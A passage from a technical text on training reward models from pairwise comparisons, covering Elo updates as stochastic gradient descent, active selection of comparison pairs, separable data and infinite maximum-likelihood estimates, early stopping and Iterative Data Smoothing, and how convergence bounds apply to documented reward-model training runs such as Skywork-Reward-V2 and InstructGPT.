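Chess organizations have used one-pass training on comparisons for decades. In the Elo system, when player i beats player j, the ratings change by

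xᵢ ← xᵢ + ησ(xⱼ − xᵢ), xⱼ ← xⱼ − ησ(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The Elo update is a step of stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with one parameter per player. Chess ratings are scaled so that a reward difference of 1 is about 174 points, so a typical maximum change of 20 points per game corresponds to a step size of η ≈ 0.115.

Elo's step size stays constant, so its ratings fluctuate indefinitely. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) studies the long-run distribution of these ratings, assuming that results follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the pair for each match is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The version it analyzes keeps every rating between −M and M, but practical systems usually have no such cap.

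Let N be the number of players and x* their true ratings. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ of the comparison covariance, here averaged over the pairing probabilities, measures how well the matches link the players. After a burn-in period, the average x̄ of the ratings over t matches satisfies, with high probability,

‖x̄ − x*‖² ≤ C·exp(4M)(log N)²/(λ²t),

provided that η is of order (log N)²/(λt). The proof runs two copies of the system with different starting ratings but the same matches. Each match brings the copies closer on average, so the influence of the starting ratings disappears at a geometric rate.

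Averaging removes the fluctuations but leaves a bias. If two players only play each other and the stronger one wins with probability 0.8, the average predicted probability of that player winning must also be 0.8 in the long run, or the ratings would keep drifting. The logistic function is concave above zero, so fluctuations lower the average prediction, and the average rating difference has to exceed its true value, log 4, to compensate. For η = 0.1, a second-order approximation gives an excess of 0.03, while the difference fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The squared bias in this example shrinks like η², but the theorem only guarantees that it shrinks like η, so the bound is probably loose for small steps.

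Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti compare their result with two bounds for maximum likelihood with capped ratings, one by Hajek, Oh and Xu and one by Shah, Balakrishnan and Bradley. They also quote a bound by Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo for regularized maximum likelihood. This bound depends on the largest true rating difference D between opponents and the ratio r of the largest to the average number of opponents. The last column of the table shows how many matches would give an RMS rating error of 0.1 for 100 players who all meet equally often, with M = 1, D = 2 and every unspecified constant set to 1.

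| Method | Order of the squared error | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged Elo | exp(4M)(log N)²/(λ²t) | 2.8 million |
| Capped maximum likelihood (Hajek and co-authors) | exp(8M) log N/(λ²t) | 34 million |
| Capped maximum likelihood (Shah and co-authors) | N exp(8M) log N/(λt) | 68 million |
| Regularized maximum likelihood | exp(2D)·r/(λ²t) | 130,000 |

The Elo bound has a smaller exponential factor than the bounds for capped maximum likelihood, but this difference comes more from the proofs than from the methods. With a typical curvature of 0.2, the large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood implies that only about 25,000 matches are needed. Which bound is smaller can also depend on who plays whom. If the 100 players form a chain and only neighbours meet, λ falls by a factor of about 2,000, and the bound of Shah and co-authors is about 85 times smaller than the Elo bound.

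### Correct win rates without convergence

Elo has another guarantee that requires neither the Bradley–Terry model nor independent matches. Each match changes a player's rating by η times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted win probability. Adding up all of a player's matches gives

actual wins − predicted wins = (final rating − initial rating)/η.

If η = 0.1 and a rating has risen from 0 to 2, the player has won exactly 20 more matches than the system predicted. This is an error of 2 percentage points over 1,000 matches and 0.2 points over 10,000. If a player always wins, their rating keeps rising, but against an opponent with a fixed rating it grows only logarithmically with the number of matches, so the error in the win rate still approaches zero.

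*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) defines gradient equilibrium as the property that the average of the gradients along the training path approaches zero. For gradient descent with a constant step size η, the average gradient over T steps equals (θ₁ − θ_{T+1})/(ηT), so it approaches zero if the parameters θ grow more slowly than T. The paper applies this result to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, and obtains predicted win rates that are unbiased for each model in the long run.

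For a reward with features, equilibrium means that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the feature differences. If one feature is response length, for example, errors that favour longer responses and errors that favour shorter ones cancel over the whole sequence when weighted by the difference in length. The identity requires training without projection, because a projection changes the parameters without a matching gradient.

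Predicted win rates can be unbiased even when the predictions for individual pairs are poor. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the three pairs meet equally often. Equal ratings give each player a probability of one half of winning any match. Each player does win half of its matches, so the predicted win rates are correct, but the prediction for every pair is off by one half.

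Gradient equilibrium also differs from low regret, and neither implies the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the loss |θ|. If θ alternates between 1 and −1, the gradients cancel but the average loss stays at 1. If θ instead approaches zero from above, the average loss approaches its minimum but every gradient equals 1. For reward modelling, equilibrium is therefore a check on systematic errors in the predictions made during training, but it doesn't show that the final parameters are close to θ*.

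### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers who can choose the pairs can ask about the directions in which the reward is least certain. Li, Qian and colleagues select the prompt and two responses whose feature difference z has the largest uncertainty, √(zᵀAₜ⁻¹z).

This rule would fix the four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues, where nearly all comparisons are between A and B and hardly any test the first parameter. It would mostly select comparisons between A and C or between B and D, whose feature differences are (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). If each pair receives half of the comparisons, Σ is the identity matrix in the first two coordinates. The coverage factor for B against C is then 1, compared with 100 for the original dataset with 10,000 comparisons.

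After T comparisons, the policy that maximizes the average of all estimated rewards loses at most on the order of d/√(κT), up to logarithms. The coverage factor disappears from the bound for the following reasons:

1. For a given prompt, let v be the feature difference between the best response and the one the policy picks. The loss is at most the average of vᵀ(θ* − θₜ) over all rounds. Each term is at most the uncertainty of v in that round times the bound on the estimation error.
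2. The rule always asks about the most uncertain pair, so the uncertainty of v never exceeds that of the pair it chose.
3. An uncertain comparison increases the determinant of Aₜ by a large factor. The determinant grows at most like a power of T with exponent d, so the squared uncertainties of the chosen pairs add up to at most order (d/κ) log T.

Without the logarithms and constants, the bound is 0.14 for ten features, W = 1 and 50,000 comparisons. For 4,096 features it is 57, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 2. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* has a bound of the same order, but its algorithm refits the reward in every round.

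Optimal design fixes each pair's share of the comparisons before labelling starts. The average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over any dataset whose comparisons cover all d directions is d, so at least one pair has a coverage factor of √d or more. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a suitable choice of shares makes √d the largest factor among all available pairs. An RMS error of 0.1 then limits the error on every pair to 0.1√d, even though the shares don't depend on the labels.

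However, this design ignores the curvature w, which depends on the unknown rewards. The active rule accounts for w in past comparisons but not in the candidates. With W = 5, it may select a pair with a margin of 10, whose outcome is almost certain. Each such comparison adds so little curvature that increasing Aₜ by 1 in that direction takes about 5,500 of them. κ remains in the bound because the rule may keep selecting the same low-curvature pair.

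According to *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, all earlier algorithms for online training need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The paper presents an algorithm for which the number grows only polynomially. The difference matters most when preferences are very one-sided, as with questions that have an objectively correct answer.

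In their experiments, Li, Qian and colleagues replaced the uncertainty calculation with a simpler rule that samples several responses and compares those with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. These are the two responses whose comparison has the most predictable outcome, so the rule can favour comparisons with low curvature. The results with 6,400 comparisons were mixed:

| Base model and method | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, selected pairs |
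|---|---|---|
| Llama, maximum likelihood | 69.51% | 69.82% |
| Llama, one-pass | 68.97% | 70.43% |
| Qwen, maximum likelihood | 67.36% | 67.25% |
| Qwen, one-pass | 66.80% | 67.11% |

Only the gain for the one-pass Llama model clearly exceeds the reported variation.

If the comparisons come from users of a deployed model, both responses should also be good. For this setting, Li, Qian and colleagues propose showing users the response with the highest estimated reward and a second response chosen for both a high estimated reward and high uncertainty about how it compares with the first. The total reward lost over T rounds is of order d√(T/κ), up to logarithmic factors.

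### What adaptive choice does to the proofs

Using the current model to choose pairs for comparison breaks the earlier proofs in two places. The basic bound requires the average gradient to equal the gradient of one fixed loss, but now it is the gradient of a loss on the pairs about which the current model is uncertain, and that loss changes during training. The regret bound still holds, but it no longer limits the expected loss on comparisons from the original source.

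The bound on the statistical error assumes that Σ is fixed while the labels vary. With active selection, earlier labels affect which comparisons enter Σ. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a developer asks about them a second time only if the first response won. The observed win rate of the first response is then 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4, so its average is 3/8 instead of 1/2.

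However, each label is still unbiased given the question, and the number of wins minus half the number of questions averages zero. Proofs for adaptive data therefore use martingale inequalities that allow the matrix to depend on past labels, which usually loosens the bound by a logarithmic factor.

Developers can also keep the basic bound, up to a constant factor, by choosing pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities. Dividing each gradient by its pair's probability relative to uniform sampling makes the average gradient correct. If every pair keeps at least a tenth of its uniform probability, the mean squared gradient length grows by a factor of at most 10, so with a suitable step size the bound 2W/√T grows by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. This correction doesn't work for a rule that always picks the most uncertain pair, because every other pair then has zero probability.

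## When the maximum-likelihood reward is infinite or overfits

The optimization gap measures progress towards the maximum-likelihood reward, so a small gap is useful only if that reward is a good target. If a model can fit every recorded preference, including the mistaken ones, the maximum-likelihood reward may be far from the true reward or, without a radius constraint, may not exist.

Suppose the first response in a pair won all ten comparisons, so that the loss has no minimum, and the feature difference has length 1. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, then increases the reward difference δ at the rate 1/(1 + exp(δ)). If training starts from δ = 0, the solution satisfies

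δ + exp(δ) = t + 1,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. For large t, δ is therefore close to log t and the loss is close to 1/t.

If the first response's true win probability is 0.8, ten wins in a row happen about 11% of the time. The true reward difference is log 4 ≈ 1.39, and training passes it early:

| Training time t | Reward difference | Loss on the dataset | Expected loss on a new comparison |
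|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 29 | 3.28 | 0.037 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.924 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 1.842 |

After time 29, the model predicts new comparisons worse than a model that gives both responses the same score, although its loss on the dataset is still falling.

### When a finite estimate exists

A dataset is separable if some θ satisfies sᵢθᵀzᵢ > 0 for every comparison. Multiplying this θ by a growing constant sends the loss to zero, so no finite θ minimizes it. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) also describes quasi-complete separation, in which some θ misranks no comparison but gives certain comparisons a margin of zero. No finite estimate exists in that case either. The four-response problem from the section on reward accuracy is an example, because without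 a radius its single comparison of B with C would push the first parameter to plus or minus infinity. A linear program can detect both kinds of separation.

In 1965, Cover calculated how often separation happens by chance. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and the feature differences are in general position, meaning any d of them are linearly independent. Let N(n, d) be the number of label patterns on n comparisons that some linear reward reproduces.

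1. When a new comparison arrives, every pattern counted in N(n, d) extends to at least one pattern on n + 1 comparisons.
2. It extends to two patterns exactly when some θ that reproduces it has margin zero on the new comparison, because a small change in θ can then produce either label.
3. Such θ form a space with one dimension fewer, so there are N(n, d − 1) patterns of this kind, and N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1).

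This is the recursion for counting coin tosses, so the probability of separation equals the probability that n − 1 tosses give at most d − 1 heads. This probability is exactly one half at n = 2d.

For a linear output layer with 4,096 features, random labels are separable with a probability of 50% at 8,192 comparisons. This probability drops abruptly, from about 98% at 8,000 comparisons to about 1% at 8,400.

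Rankings are easier to fit than the number of comparisons suggests, because a reward that orders every neighbouring pair of responses correctly also orders every other pair correctly. When annotators rank nine responses at a time, 512 rankings produce 18,432 comparisons but only 4,096 neighbouring pairs. If the feature differences of those neighbouring pairs are linearly independent, a linear reward with 4,096 features can fit all 18,432 comparisons, whatever the rankings are.

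A fully fine-tuned network can fit far more comparisons. For small parameter changes, its reward is approximately linear, and its feature vector is the gradient of the reward with respect to every parameter, which has billions of entries. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, note that n linearly independent feature vectors are separable under any labels, because the equations θᵀzᵢ = sᵢ then always have a solution. The dimension is so large that it hardly limits how many comparisons can have linearly independent feature vectors. The linear approximation may fail before training fits every label, but it suggests that noisy labels alone will not prevent a large network from reaching a loss near zero. The exception is a pair that appears in the dataset with conflicting labels, because no reward can fit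 both.

Real labels also depend on the responses, which makes separation more likely than with coin tosses. Candès and Sur assume normally distributed features and labels that follow the logistic model. As n and d grow together, a finite estimate exists with probability approaching one if d/n is below

h = minₜ E[max(tV − Z, 0)²],

and with probability approaching zero if d/n is above it. Here Z is a standard normal variable. V is the size of the true reward difference divided by its standard deviation, with a plus sign if the better response won and a minus sign if it lost. Evaluating the formula numerically gives these thresholds for 4,096 features:

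| Standard deviation of true reward differences | Comparisons won by the better response | h | Comparisons needed for a finite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random labels) | 50% | 0.50 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | about 11,900 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.22 | about 18,500 |

Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted boundary. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from normal to elliptical distributions of features. By these figures, 50,000 comparisons are enough to give a finite estimate for a linear output layer, so infinite estimates are mainly a problem for small datasets, rarely compared responses and fully fine-tuned networks.

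### What gradient descent does on separable data

On separable data, the parameters grow without limit but their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that for a small enough constant step size and almost every separable dataset,

θₜ = ŵ log t + a bounded remainder.

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every preferred response a reward at least 1 higher than its alternative. It points in the max-margin direction, which makes the smallest of these reward differences, or margins, as large as possible for a given parameter length. Gradient descent converges to this direction because the gradient from a well-fitted comparison shrinks like exp(−m), where m is its margin. The comparisons with the smallest margins soon supply almost all of the gradient, so the parameters grow in the direction that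 fits those comparisons.

The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

Even without a minimum, a finite-time bound is possible. With full gradients and a step size η of at most 1, a lemma in the paper by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues implies, for every parameter vector u,

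L(θₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Let γ be the smallest reward difference that the max-margin direction achieves with parameters of length 1. Choosing u in that direction with length (log t)/γ gives every comparison a margin of at least log t. With η = 1, the bound becomes

L(θₜ) ≤ 1/t + (log t)²/(2γ²t).

For γ = 0.1, this is 0.42 after 10,000 passes and 0.0095 after a million. Noisy labels tend to make γ small because they make some comparisons contradict others with similar features.

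Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the same rates for stochastic gradient descent with a small fixed step size, with or without replacement. They need neither averaging nor shrinking steps because the gradient of every comparison goes to zero on separable data. For sampling without replacement, their proof requires a fixed step size roughly inversely proportional to the number of minibatches per pass, because it also covers orders chosen by an adversary.

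Soudry and colleagues also show that the loss on held-out data grows at least like log t if the max-margin direction misorders even one held-out example. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 of training their image classifier, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They therefore recommend using validation error rather than validation loss to decide when to stop training.

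This advice is riskier for reward models because classification depends only on the sign of the output, whereas reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. If a reward model's scale grows as its accuracy improves, it can still produce a worse policy unless the developer adjusts the penalty. Soudry and colleagues also find that the Adam optimizer does not converge to the same direction as gradient descent, so the max-margin result may not describe reward models trained with Adam.

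### Large step sizes

The 1/t rate assumes a step size small enough for stable training. With a much larger step size η, the loss first oscillates and then decreases steadily, roughly like 1/(ηt). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the parameters still approach the max-margin direction.

A larger η speeds up the second phase but may lengthen the first. Crawshaw and Liu conjectured in 2026 that the length of the first phase has a limit that does not depend on η, which they had proved for two features. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disprove the conjecture. For a fixed number of examples and a small enough γ, the worst-case length is of order

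(log η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2.

The extra logarithms arise because a comparison that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can repeatedly become important again. Since the growth is only polylogarithmic, a developer who plans T steps can choose η = exp(aT^(1/k)) for a small constant a and reach a loss of order exp(−aT^(1/k))/T. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) similarly uses a step size of 1/ε to reach a loss of ε in a number of steps polylogarithmic in 1/ε, where the power of the logarithm depends on the margin and the rank of the data.

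These rates don't help a reward model with many features. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, k is 4,094, and T^(1/k) is only 1.003 after a million steps. Large constant steps are also risky if the data turn out not to be separable. Wen and colleagues cite results in which gradient descent then approaches a repeating cycle.

Gradient descent can converge quickly without oscillating. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and Manupriya, 2026) proves exponential convergence for gradient descent with step sizes that grow on a fixed schedule while training stays stable, and for stochastic gradient descent with an adaptive step size. All of these methods reach a very low training loss sooner, which is a disadvantage if the low loss comes from fitting noise.

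### Radius, weight decay and early stopping

There are three common ways to keep the reward finite, and they have different effects on the target and on the convergence bound.

When the parameters are restricted to a ball of radius W, the bound 2W/√T applies whether or not the data are separable. But on separable data the target lies on the boundary of the ball, so the developer's choice of W sets the scale of the rewards.

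Weight decay, with plain gradient descent, amounts to adding (ν/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. The penalized loss always has exactly one minimum, and the parameters there have length at most √(2 log 2/ν), because otherwise the penalty alone would exceed the loss at θ = 0. The penalty also adds curvature ν in every direction. The proof of the 1/T rate therefore works without projection and without the constant κ. With steps of 2/(ν(t + 1)) the parameters never grow longer than 2/ν, so the penalized gradients have length at most 4, and the weighted average of the iterates has an expected gap of at most

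32/(ν(T + 1)).

For ν = 0.01, this bound is 0.0032 after a million steps, compared with 0.010 from the basic bound with W = 5, but the first number is for the gap in the penalized loss, so the two have different targets. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that, for full gradients on separable data, a large constant step size reduces the number of steps from roughly the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature) to its square root.

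Early stopping leaves the loss function unchanged and ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. The bound L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt) still applies, and the natural choice for u is the true parameters θ*. Stopping at step t has an effect similar to weight decay with ν = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, Wu and colleagues prove that the parameter vectors produced by early stopping and weight decay are at most 45 degrees apart and that the ratio of their lengths lies between 0.585 and 3.415.

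For the pair whose first response won ten times out of ten, the methods give the following results. The true reward difference is 1.39.

| Method | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|
| No regularization | grows without limit |
| Radius W = 2 | 2.00 |
| Weight decay ν = 0.1 | 1.63 |
| Early stopping at time 10 | 2.18 |

Each method could match the true difference exactly with the right setting, but that setting depends on the unknown true reward. Developers therefore usually choose the setting using held-out comparisons.

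### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, study training to full convergence on data in which some responses are rarely compared. They prove that for any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a problem with three responses in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully optimized reward's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's by an arbitrarily large amount.

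In their construction, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Each of the n comparisons is between the first and third responses with probability 1/n, and otherwise between the first and second. With probability at least 0.36, the dataset contains exactly one comparison of the first and third responses, and the third response wins that comparison with probability about 0.27. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts its reward infinitely far above the first response's.

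This theorem describes the limit of training, and the loss it predicts would take far too long to appear in practice. The rare pair makes up only 1/n of new comparisons, so for n = 1,000, raising the expected loss by 1 would require a reward difference of about 1,370. Gradient descent would take roughly exp(1,370) steps to reach that difference.

The policy fails much sooner, because the third response's reward only has to exceed the first's. Under gradient flow from equal rewards, this happens at a training time of about 0.6n, which is about 60 passes for updates on single comparisons with a step size of 0.01. A policy that picks the response with the highest reward then loses 1. Stopping training before that point prevents this loss. Zhu and colleagues show that after one full gradient step from equal rewards, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so a response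 with a single win cannot rank first if another has hundreds more wins than losses.

Their algorithm, Iterative Data Smoothing, changes the labels during training. Every label starts at 1 or 0, depending on which response won. In each epoch, the algorithm does two things:

1. It updates the reward model by gradient descent on the logistic loss, using the current labels as target probabilities.
2. It replaces each label y with (1 − β)y + βp, where p is the model's new predicted probability and β is a number between 0 and 1.

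The model learns the observed win rate of a frequently compared pair before that pair's labels change much. For a rarely compared pair, the model's prediction stays close to its initial value of one half, so the labels drift towards one half and the pair stops affecting the reward.

The method also depends on stopping training in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that when each response has its own score, as in the three-response example, the two updates have only one stationary point, where all responses have equal rewards. The predictions stay close to the observed win rates only once the model has had enough time to learn and while β times the training time is still small. They also tried a version with a stationary point at the true reward differences, but it overfitted and performed worse.

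The first test of Iterative Data Smoothing used 60 comparisons of 10 or 20 responses, a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.001. The expected loss of ordinary maximum likelihood eventually rose, while that of Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. This experiment used one random seed.

The neural network experiments used reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the true reward and generated the labels through the Bradley–Terry model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, whereas with Iterative Data Smoothing the held-out loss fell until convergence. The best checkpoint from each method was then used to train a policy with 125 million parameters. The policy's true reward began to decline within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model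 but kept rising under the smoothed one.

These experiments used β = 0.7, so after three epochs the original label has a weight of only 0.3³, or 2.7%. The theorem requires the labels to stay almost unchanged, so the experiments don't test it. The implementation also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which may account for some of the benefit.

### Later evidence on stopping early

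Wu, Bartlett and colleagues explain more generally why full convergence is harmful. They study logistic regression with normally distributed features, labels that follow the model, and at least as many feature directions as examples. If gradient descent runs forever, its expected loss on new data goes to infinity and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant. If it stops at a suitable time, the expected loss approaches that of the true parameters as the dataset grows.

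They also compare classification errors, which do not depend on the scale of the parameters. For a broad class of problems, any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many. This also affects reward models, because rescaling rewards after training cannot correct a wrong ordering.

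Their stopping rule requires knowledge of the true parameters. In its simpler form, training stops when the loss on the dataset first falls to the loss of θ* on the same data. The distance argument behind the basic bound shows why this is a natural place to stop. For gradient flow and the true parameters, it gives

d/dt ½‖θ − θ*‖² = −∇L(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ*) ≤ −(L(θ) − L(θ*)).

The parameters therefore keep moving closer to θ* while the training loss is above the true reward's loss. Once the training loss falls below that level, reducing the optimization gap further can make the learned reward worse. On separable data without regularization, it eventually does, because the parameters grow without limit.

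The true reward's optimization gap depends on whether a finite estimate exists. If n is much larger than d, this gap is about d/(2n), or 0.041 in the earlier example with 50,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, and reducing the training gap below that makes little difference. On separable data the lowest possible loss is zero, so the true reward's gap is its entire loss. This is about 0.5 if people choose the better response 80% of the time, and reducing the training loss from there towards zero only fits noise.

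Developers can estimate the average loss of the true probabilities by asking annotators the same questions more than once. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% retest agreement. If the repeated answers are independent, this average loss is between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A reward model with a training loss of 0.1 on such data has memorized much of the label noise.

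## Checking a bound against a real training run

A convergence bound applies to a real training run only to the extent that the run meets the bound's assumptions. Training a large reward model violates several of them, but developers can measure most of these violations, and signs of some appear in ordinary training logs.

### A documented run

*Skywork-Reward-V2* covers eight open reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper gives the dataset size, batch size and learning rate of its final runs, but not the optimizer or the number of passes over the data. The Skywork team took its final settings from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which does name its optimizer.

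| | *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 26 million | about 15 million |
| Source of labels | people and language models | votes on Stack Exchange answers |
| Batch size | 10,240 | about 10,000 |
| Passes | not given (one in development runs) | one |
| Updates | 2,539 per pass | 1,536 |
| Optimizer | not given | Adam, weight decay 0.1 |
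| Learning rate | constant, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | warm-up, then constant, 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reported results | 85.8% average accuracy on seven benchmarks | logistic loss on 12 test sets |

The Skywork model's accuracy ranges from 77.3% on human votes between chatbot answers to 96.4% on RewardBench, an older benchmark. It agreed with people 81.2% of the time on an internal held-out set.

The team used batches of 256 in development runs. Switching to 10,240 did not change final performance and used about 35% less compute. One pass then has one-fortieth as many updates, so the basic bound 2W/√T becomes 6.3 times larger. The unchanged performance fits better with the minibatch bound, which depends mainly on the number of comparisons processed. However, the learning rate changed at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

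The calculations below assume a single pass.

### Bounded features and convexity

The output layer meets the bounded-feature requirement because Llama models rescale the last hidden state to a roughly fixed length, about 64 for 4,096 entries. But when training updates every layer, the features change at every step. The gradient of the reward difference with respect to all 8 billion parameters then replaces the feature difference z, and no layer limits that gradient's length.

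A developer can calculate that length from the gradient of a single comparison, which equals this vector multiplied by the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. If the gradient has length 3 and the probability was 0.1, the vector has length 30. Training logs often contain only the length of the batch gradient, which can hide a few extreme comparisons. Isolated spikes or frequent gradient clipping in the logs suggest that the assumption fails.

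The loss is generally not convex once training changes the hidden layers. A developer can test for convexity by averaging the parameters of two checkpoints and computing the loss at the average. If that loss is higher than the mean of the two checkpoints' losses, the loss is not convex between them, and there is no reason to prefer the averaged iterate.

Training logs can also provide evidence about whether the loss is convex. On a convex loss, gradient descent with full gradients and a small enough step size η never lengthens the gradient, because each step changes it from g to (I − ηH)g, where H is the average Hessian along the step. In a model with 72 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues saw the gradient spike and the loss suddenly drop after about 12.6 million comparisons, or some 1,230 updates. They suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences, but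 the loss curve alone cannot establish this. The spike doesn't prove that the loss is nonconvex either, because Adam's steps can lengthen the gradient even on a convex loss.

Some proofs for neural networks recover near-convexity by assuming that the network is very wide and its parameters stay close to their starting values, but their bounds include an extra error term that depends on the width. Adam usually moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, or 0.0076 in total over 2,539 updates. A typical weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs is around 1/√4,096, or 0.016, in size, so it could move by about half its size. Comparing the first and last checkpoints shows how far the parameters actually moved.

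### What a nonconvex analysis can promise

Without convexity, it is still possible to prove that gradients become small. Suppose that the loss curves upwards or downwards by at most 1 in any direction, that the gradient of a single comparison has variance at most 4, and that all rewards start out equal. For η ≤ 1, a plain gradient step on a batch of b comparisons then lowers the loss on average by at least

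(η/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖² − 2η²/b.

The loss starts at log 2 and cannot fall below zero, so adding up T steps gives

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2 log 2/(ηT) + 4η/b.

With T = 2,539, b = 10,240 and η = 1, the right side is about 0.0009, so the RMS gradient length along the path is at most 0.031. With W = 5, two parameter vectors in the ball are at most 10 apart, so if the loss were convex, a gradient of that length would limit the gap to 10 × 0.031 = 0.31.

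For a nonconvex loss, the gradient can be small while the gap is large. A minimal example is a network with reward r = uvx, where x is the input and u and v are the parameters. At u = v = 0 the gradient is zero, but the model gives every response the same reward and its loss is log 2. The result also describes the average over the path, so it does not guarantee a small gradient at the last iterate. The curvature of an 8-billion-parameter network is unknown and may be far above 1, which would require a smaller step size and weaken the bound.

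### Uniform sampling from a curated dataset

Shuffling makes it easy to sample a finished dataset almost uniformly and at most doubles the basic bound. How comparisons enter the dataset is a larger problem. The Skywork team repeatedly trained a reward model, tested it on human-verified comparisons and searched for similar ones to label. If the model gave the verified preference a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so they retrieved one when p was 0.9.

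This selection does not affect the optimization gap, which is defined on the dataset as it is. But a low loss on a dataset, curated or not, does not imply a low loss on comparisons from users. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons barely improved the Skywork team's initial model, and training on all the popular public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, compared with 69.4 for the best single dataset. More data lowers the one-pass bound 2W/√n, but the bound applies only to new comparisons from the same mixture.

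Filtering by label can also change the scale of the reward. The team kept about 5 million comparisons without relabelling them because their labels agreed with both a reward model trained on human-verified data and a second judge. Suppose people prefer the first of two responses 70% of the time, and such a filter removes every label that favours the second. The remaining labels all favour the first, so the fitted reward difference grows towards the limit set by the radius or by early stopping, although the true difference is log(7/3) ≈ 0.85.

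The Skywork filter removed many errors. When people checked its work, they agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its flips. But to find out whether the filter also exaggerated preferences, a developer needs human comparisons that did not go through it. A much higher loss on those comparisons than on the curated ones, together with overconfident predictions, would suggest that it did.

### Correlated comparisons

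*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes what can happen when comparisons are not independent. Labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They then put all comparisons from one prompt into a single batch element, which stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy and loss on validation data. This also reduced computation, because the model had to process each response only once.

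Grouping comparisons by prompt helps because the one-pass bound requires each comparison to be new when training reaches it. When comparisons are shuffled individually, the model has often already trained on the same responses and the same labeller's ranking. Grouping makes each prompt one fresh draw, so the bound applies again, with n equal to the number of prompts, about 33,000 here.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of large batches. If the gradients of any two comparisons from a prompt have correlation ρ, averaging m of them reduces the noise as much as averaging

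m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For m = 36 and ρ = 0.2, this is only 4.5.

The Skywork team removed duplicates only if the conversation and both responses matched, so several comparisons in its dataset can share a prompt. Developers can check whether this matters during the first pass through the data by comparing the loss on each batch, computed before the update, with the loss on held-out prompts from the same source. The two should match. If the batch loss is clearly lower, the comparisons are not independent. Splitting the data by comparison would hide the problem, because the same prompts would then appear in both the training and held-out sets.

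### Plain gradient steps and Adam

The basic proof requires the average step to point along the negative gradient. Adam instead keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, a, and of its square, v, and updates the parameter by −ηa/√v, with a small constant added to the denominator. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, separately from the gradient.

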